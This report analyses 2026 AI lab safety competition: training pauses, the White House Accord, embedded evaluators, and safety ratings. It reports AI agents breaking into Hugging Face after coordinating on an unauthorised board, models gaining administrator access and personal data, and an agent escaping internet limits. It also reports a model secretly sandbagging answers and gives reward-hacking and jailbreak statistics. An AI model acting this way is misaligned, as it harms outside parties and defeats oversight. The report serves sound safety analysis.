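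Nearly all of the safeguards are aimed at people who misuse a model rather than at a model that acts against its developer. Government concern explains this imbalance better than customer demand does, since customers reward neither kind of safeguard much. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the country's largest banks to discuss the danger of AI-assisted hacking. There was no comparable emergency over loss of control before July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a C− for its work on existential safety, and objected that studying a model's inner workings or reading its reasoning may detect a problem without preventing it.

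Technical difficulty is another explanation. A company can write down what a request for a dangerous virus looks like, but has no equally clear description of a model that is hiding its intentions. Some measures help a little with both problems. Anthropic designed its limits on outgoing data to guard against human thieves, but they would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself to another computer.

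One restriction on Fable 5 went beyond preventing ordinary misuse. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when users asked for help building highly capable AI, the model gave deliberately worse answers without telling them. Slowing that work could delay the point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. It would also hinder Anthropic's competitors, who do the same work. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the rule so that Fable 5 openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the restriction even though it angered developers who are among its most valuable customers.

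## Paused training, withheld models and outside evaluators in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to METR's August report, OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

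Similar disclosures followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, as well as a testing incident reported by Meta. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the four sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours and that in one, a model given an impossible task gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

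### Whether haste contributed

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack was brief. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two on their first visit and the rest over two return visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or lacked key details. The investigators concentrated on what OpenAI's agents had done and why, so their work provides little evidence about whether the company had been in a hurry.

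OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and its main training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI therefore had adequate protection but was not using it in this test. Switching off the model's refusals for the hacking test did not justify leaving it unmonitored.

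The gap in monitoring could be due to haste, since extending the monitoring takes computing power and engineers' time, or to a misjudgment of what the agents could do. To tell which, we would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI had proposed monitoring such tests and been turned down because of a deadline. Tomek Korbak says he gave warnings about monitoring before OpenAI fired him. His account suggests that some staff saw a related danger, but not that OpenAI neglected it because of a rival's progress.

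Anthropic's failures had a more ordinary cause. During tests with an outside partner, someone left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions said to disable web access. People make this kind of mistake even when they aren't rushed, though rushing makes it more common. The length of the sessions is more troubling, because it suggests that nobody was watching closely enough to stop a model within ten hours. OpenAI later introduced a system that should alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

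### What stopped, and for how long

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. RL on hacking or programming tasks gives a model tools and many chances to misuse them.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running in research clusters with code or internet tools | Varied from job to job |
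| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | More than two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Some outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| Anthropic, disclosed 26 October | The start of pretraining for a new base model | More than a month |
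| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

OpenAI's summer pauses resulted from both the attack and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was preparing. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Although Astra had played no part in the attack, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on the model, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet that standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first,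 so some capabilities work had to wait longer.

The delay produced measurable improvements. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test in which a model facing a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest RL run, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

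The improvements did not last. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused its other work with tools on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI had resumed large-scale training before its controls were good enough, or at least before it knew whether they were.

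A week later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back. By then, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

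OpenAI withheld the model it had planned to release in October, but it published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* before the end of the year, so customers waited at most three months for a replacement. GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the 6.1 generation, was already on sale. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra and reported that the new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

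### What the delays cost

A lead typically lasts about seven weeks, so a two-week pause equals more than a quarter of one and a month-long pause more than half. This comparison somewhat overstates the setback, because other work continued during each pause. Still, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

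Both companies paused, although the strict form of a race to the bottom predicts that such close competitors would not. They did so in the same year that they and others were weakening their written promises to pause, so in this respect their behaviour was better than their documents. Neither appears to have made its pause depend on the other's, although stopping was probably easier because both had trouble in the same summer.

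OpenAI strengthened its research environments after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic suspended tests after its models had done the same, so these measures are weaker evidence of restraint. Hugging Face had already made the first attack public, which left OpenAI little choice but to respond. The precautions for Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI applied them to a model that had harmed nobody. Anthropic's delay to pretraining also seems to have been preventive. It was meant to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for it as well.

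A commercial penalty for pausing training is hard to find in the revenue figures. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent from the second quarter to the third, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI. He mentions Astra's quality, the unpopularity of several Claude Opus models, and Claude Fable's data-retention rule, a safeguard that probably lost sales. But OpenAI did comparatively well in a quarter when it had paused some of its most important training. A short pause was clearly not ruinous, though it may still reduce later revenue, since a quarter's revenue comes mostly from models already on sale.

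### The argument over pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: labs would admit outside evaluators to work among their staff, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. As Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus, Anthropic promises embedded evaluators regardless, but a slower pace only if the whole industry agrees. He also finds in it a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. The company was willing to stop for a month to fix a particular weakness, but not to give up using AI to build better AI unless others did too.

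Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that Altman argued for pacing development under a federal framework rather than stopping it. Altman also criticized companies that will be responsible only if others are. This criticism goes further than Amodei's position because it rejects competition as an excuse, and it is hard to reconcile with the competitor clause in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

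On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can be trusted to stop when its own model needs more work. Events that summer partly support this view, but OpenAI recognised that its agents needed closer supervision only after they had broken into another company.

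The US government chose something closer to Zuckerberg's position. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
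- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A standard that binds all the leading American labs could reduce each lab's fear of being the only careful one. However, National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that this standard has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test, so a company could satisfy it with a shallow audit. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed.

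### Safety cases and embedded assessors

OpenAI had already described how it wanted outsiders to check its work. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, and includes what remains uncertain. OpenAI now uses safety cases when deciding whether to continue training a model, as well as whether to release it.

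In its work for OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine four claims that make up such an argument: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim supports the third, because finding no attempts in a model's records is weak evidence if the model can plan without leaving readable traces.

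On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access to its internal models, data and staff. The four agreements differ greatly in how much access they give to each.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, code and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
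| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Saved versions and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety-case documents | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

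Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks for its assessment, starting in early December, and intends to return for a longer one in early 2027. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second study, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

The publication rules give Apollo more freedom than a company's usual confidentiality terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

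Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. Transluce takes no payment, will publicly list which access requests OpenAI granted or refused, and will give an unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The biggest restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The July attack came mainly from such a model, so the public could remain uninformed about the kind of system involved.

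### How the terms compare with Altman's pledge

Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help investigators find blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage anyone with a complaint.

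UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In October, METR had asked for a broad survey of misbehaviour and for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, who lost his job at the same time, said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain at all.

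Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the published terms independently support the men's main point.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen embedded assessments, which have no established standards yet. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Starting with a trial is reasonable when assessors will see some of a company's most valuable secrets. The trial is also a clear advance on earlier practice. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection, under a confidentiality agreement. METR can now examine the records of a training run and choose its own priorities within that run.

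A more serious gap, which Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, is that none of the four assessments will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. OpenAI's September document had included almost the same question, whether staff had actually met the conditions of a safety case. An assessor could confirm that a test was well designed without learning that a manager had skipped it to meet a launch date, which is the most important thing an outsider could find out as evidence about a race to the bottom.

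Anthropic made its pledge first and maintains it in its prospectus, but does not yet have a working programme. Its safety policy includes a yearly outside check on procedures, which would cover some of what OpenAI's agreements leave out.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI went ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced the company to act, and notes that California sued it the same week. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily. Altman made his promise 17 days before the White House Accord, in direct response to Anthropic's, so OpenAI was initially matching a rival's higher standard. In November OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord, which calls for much less than Altman had promised. Transluce's list of granted and refused requests, due after its six weeks end in January 2027, should give the first detailed record of how much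 OpenAI was willing to show.

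## Outside ratings of the companies

Several outside groups compare AI companies' safety practices, mostly using what the companies have published. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has had four editions since 2024. As of early December, the institute listed the July 2026 edition as the latest.

### How the index works

For that edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities or has a policy for whistleblowers. They used system cards, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks available up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions about information that companies seldom publish, and five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, five of them professors, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best.

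The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and gives each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. A company that drops from B to C in one domain therefore loses 0.17 points overall.

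The overall letter grades can mislead because scores are rounded down to the nearest grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. The table therefore gives the numerical scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

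| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
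| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | |
| Alibaba | | | 0.98 | 0.87 | |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 | |

### What the changing list does to the average

The institute added one company in each edition after the first, and the newcomers scored poorly. The average for all companies therefore shows a different trend from the average for the six companies rated in every edition.

| Average score | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
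|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the edition | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| The six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Meta, Z.ai and xAI | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

In the first half of 2026, the overall average fell by 0.28 points. Adding Mistral accounts for about two-fifths of that fall, since the other eight companies fell by 0.16 on average. Over the whole period, the overall average hardly changed, while the six original companies gained 0.38 points. Changes in which companies were rated also exaggerated the latest fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

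Some of the newcomers are not close rivals of the leaders. The institute requires at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which helps explain why it included Mistral. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten when the institute drew up the list. An average over all nine companies is therefore a poor measure of how competition affected the frontier labs.

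The scores fit a widening gap between companies better than a general decline. In 2024 the three leaders averaged 0.83 points more than Meta, Z.ai and xAI. By July 2026 the gap was 1.37 points, because the leaders had gained 0.65 and the other three only 0.11. But Meta was improving, so the lower group did not move together.

Some of the movement in the scores is probably noise. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and lost 0.55 in the next edition, and Z.ai fell, rose and fell again. Companies rarely change their safety practice that fast in both directions. The highest-scoring companies publish more, so their scores may be steadier, but even for them a change of a few hundredths of a point is too small to interpret.

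### The domains that moved

The next table compares the grades from December 2025 with those from July 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | D → D− |
| Current harms | C+ → B− | C− → C | C → C | D+ → D− | F → F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B− | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C− | D+ → D |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F |
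| Governance | B− → B | C+ → C | C− → C− | D → D+ | D → F |
| Information sharing | A− → B+ | B → B− | C → B− | D− → D+ | C → D |

Grades for risk assessment and information sharing fell most widely, each dropping for six of the eight companies that appear in both editions. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. Hardly any company had a genuinely independent review of its tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". These are serious gaps, but the grades may have fallen because reviewers had come to expect more.

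Meta rose from sixth place to fourth because it documented more and ran more tests, but its grade for current harms fell. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Because the overall grade is an average, it doesn't show that Meta's procedures and disclosure improved while its record of harm worsened.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with its largest losses in information sharing and governance. It also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, which lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the indicators, and leaves reviewers with less evidence elsewhere. Some of its fall may therefore reflect silence. Conversely, the Grok image scandal could hardly lower xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F before the scandal began.

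The leaders' scores stayed stable even though reviewers complained that companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks even rose, from C+ to B−, in the edition that criticised it for retreating from its pledge. That domain covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. A company can add all of these while removing its pledge to pause, the commitment that would restrict it most.

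Averaging also weakens strong objections. The harshest comment on Anthropic's retreat came from one reviewer, and the institute combined that reviewer's grade with others. Even if the whole panel had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, half-letter gains in two other domains would have cancelled the effect on its overall score. The lost pledge may matter more to the question of a race to the bottom than any of those gains, but the formula can't reflect that.

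### Ratings of frameworks and promises

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings and some of its evidence in the safety framework domain of its own ratings, though the institute's own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore only partly independent confirmation.

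In July 2025 TIME reported SaferAI's scores as 35 per cent for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but was 0.70 points behind it in that month's AI Safety Index. A company can write a fairly thorough framework and still do little of the testing, research and disclosure that the index also covers.

The two ratings also moved in opposite directions for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies' SaferAI scores had fallen since October 2024, according to TIME, while their scores in the index had risen since its first edition. In May 2025 Anthropic had narrowed its promise to protect models against theft by insiders, the kind of change that should show up more easily in a rating of frameworks alone. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after several companies had rewritten their frameworks, so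 the 2025 scores do not apply to the current versions.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping the voluntary commitments that began in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

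The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models, because the researchers could give credit only for what was public. The Future of Life Institute faced the same problem and left companies' investment in protecting their model weights out of its index. Neither rating therefore measures how secure the models are.

Another weakness of commitment scorecards is that a company may be able to raise its score by dropping promises it isn't keeping. A company that keeps eight of its ten promises scores 80 per cent, but if it deletes the other two, it scores 100 per cent without changing anything it does. The White House scorecard avoids this by using a fixed set of promises. A scorecard based on each company's current safety framework would rate a company well just after it had weakened its pledges.

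### Ratings of how models behave

Other ratings come from testing the models directly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers misuse, the strength of safeguards, and how agents behave while working for users. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, and it collects new attacks through public contests with cash prizes.

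One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without properly completing its task. The table combines the tracker's results with those iAfrica took from a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
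| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

xAI does badly here, as in the Future of Life Institute's index. But Google DeepMind's models range from 8 to 63 per cent, a wider spread than the one between Anthropic and xAI. A single grade for the company conceals which product a customer is getting.

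The order changes again for prompt injection, GPT-Red's main method of attack. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. A series of 15 attacks compromised them only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, did worst, at 94.3 per cent.

Both of these faults annoy customers, so good results are consistent with a market that rewards some kinds of safety. Tests of safeguards against biological weapons are better evidence about harm to people who aren't customers. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt got past these safeguards 2.9 per cent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed about 36 per cent of the time against Astra and 62 per cent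 against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests in July, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. In that month's AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind received the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. The company was apparently better at describing and testing for dangers than at safeguarding Gemini 3.1 Pro.

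FAR.AI's results also show why an average can be the wrong measure of misuse risk. An attacker who can choose among four models will pick the easiest to break, so stronger safeguards on the others offer little protection.

Behavioural ratings are also limited, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and a score does not show how much work the developer did or how its unreleased models behave. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. But it has commercial interests in AI security, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models lead a ranking. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Gray Swan had worked with Nvidia on 12 new benchmarks.

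### Objections to the AI Safety Index

The indicators changed between editions, so comparisons over the longest periods are the least reliable. In 2024 xAI and Zhipu each got a C for "transparency and communication", ahead of Anthropic's D+. The institute later renamed the domain "information sharing", and by July 2026 Anthropic had a B+ in it while xAI and Zhipu each had a D. This reversal suggests that the questions changed as well as the companies' answers. Judging by the letter grades, the domain accounts for about three-fifths of Anthropic's overall gain since 2024 and a third of OpenAI's.

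The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added only two, on serious incidents and military use. But reviewers applied the military-use indicator unevenly. The institute says they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans.

Reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that around 120 girls were killed. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not break Anthropic's rules because a human made the final decision. Anthropic still received the highest grade for current harms because that domain also covers benchmark results, privacy and watermarking.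 It ranked first in the index because it compared well on many practices, which does not establish that its models did the least harm.

The panel also changed slightly, with Robert Trager of Oxford joining for the latest edition. Because not every reviewer grades every domain, one person can noticeably change a score. If four people grade a domain and a newcomer grades a full letter lower than the person they replaced, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04, which is as large as the average change for the three leaders in 2026. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot correct for this effect.

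Dependence on published documents is a more serious problem, which the institute acknowledges. Its staff cannot verify most company claims and must assume official reports are true. They also cannot always tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little of what it does. This favours companies that write well and disclose often, and it penalises those that rely on national rules instead of their own policies. To reduce that bias, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation.

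The institute that publishes the index is also an advocate, and its home page lists the index beside campaigns such as Protect What's Human. One indicator measures whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still test its models carefully. The institute's presentation can also be more negative than its numbers. Six of the seven returning companies had improved in one edition, which Cumming (2025) announced under the title *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, although he did mention incremental progress.

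An advocate's outlook is more likely to lower every company's grade than to change their order. Removing existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's main concern, would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9 and OpenAI's from 2.28 to between 2.4 and 2.5, but the ranking of the top four would stay the same. Readers who reject the institute's view of extreme risk can still learn from its comparisons between companies.

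Mistral, which came last, replied that the framework does not suit open models. That is fair for some indicators, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop users from retraining it to remove its safeguards, and cannot monitor how they use it on their own computers. But the company can still test the model before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Testing matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw it later. Z.ai also publishes weights but scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Also, Mistral's main model in the 2025 transparency index was closed.

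### Whether the same grade means the same standard

The institute asks reviewers to grade the companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them. An absolute standard could be a fixed list of good practices or the level of protection that current models require. The two give very different grades when models become more dangerous.

Suppose a company's models require 10 kinds of safety test in one year and 20 two years later, and the company runs 5 and then 10. Its score rises from 50% to 100% if raters keep using the original list, but stays at 50% if they update the list to match what its models now require. The company has doubled the number of tests it runs, but the number of missing tests has also doubled, from 5 to 10.

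Some of the index's criteria are fixed, while others depend on the models a company has or plans to build. Whether a company has signed the European code of practice, for example, doesn't depend on how capable its models are. Risk assessment covers the current flagship model, so the same tests can earn a lower grade when that model changes. For existential safety, reviewers compare a company's plans with the systems it intends to build. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan to manage it safely.

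Anthropic scored 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. In between, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The published grades don't show whether the reviewers raised their expectations to match this capability. If they did, Anthropic had to do considerably more to keep its score; otherwise, it received nearly the same score with less protection relative to the danger.

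## Telling competitive pressure apart from other causes

Ratings can show that a company's safety practice changed, but they show little about why. Many specialists already blame competition. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts were forecasting harm over the next five years, and they didn't have to show that any particular company had dropped a safeguard because of a rival.

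### What other causes would leave behind

A confounder is another cause that varies with competition and could explain the same change in safety practice. The table lists eight plausible confounders and the evidence each would leave, with competition in the first row for comparison.

| Cause | Trace it would leave | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The change follows a rival's move, is larger where rivals are closer, and staff discuss the rival beforehand | OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 |
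| Company growth | Safety effort rises more slowly than the total, whether rivals are near or far | Safety spending as a share of Anthropic's revenue |
| New law | The companies it covers change together, around a deadline | System cards on launch day since January 2026 |
| Political pressure | The change follows an election, an order or a contract demand | Meta's looser moderation |
| Changed risk estimate | Test results come first, and only the danger in question is affected | Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders |
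| Better tools | The work takes less time or money but finds or blocks as much | Anthropic's cheaper classifiers |
| Incident | Practice tightens within weeks, first at the company where something went wrong | OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face attack |
| New leadership | The change follows an appointment and stays within one company | A new safety chief who reorganises the teams |
| Share listing | Changes cluster around filing dates and extend beyond safety | OpenAI's streamlining in 2026 |

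Some of these causes may result from competition. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic was counting on money from the stock market to pay for its chips, and it needs many of those chips to keep up with its rivals. If preparing for the listing had led it to cut a test, competition would have contributed to the cut. An analysis that treated the listing as a separate cause would underestimate the effect of competition.

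Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027, so a change that appeared only at Anthropic that autumn might be due to the listing. Outside shareholders can't easily force such a change, because Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, but the founders could still want a high share price. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before trading began, but we can't tell from the date alone whether the company was thinking of investors, of OpenAI, or of neither.

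### Looking for changes after a rival's release

An event study estimates the effect of a known event by comparing what happened just after it with what would have happened without it, which is usually estimated from earlier behaviour. Suppose a lab normally tests its models for 40 days, but after a rival launches a better model, it tests its next one for only 31. The estimated effect of the launch is a cut of 9 days.

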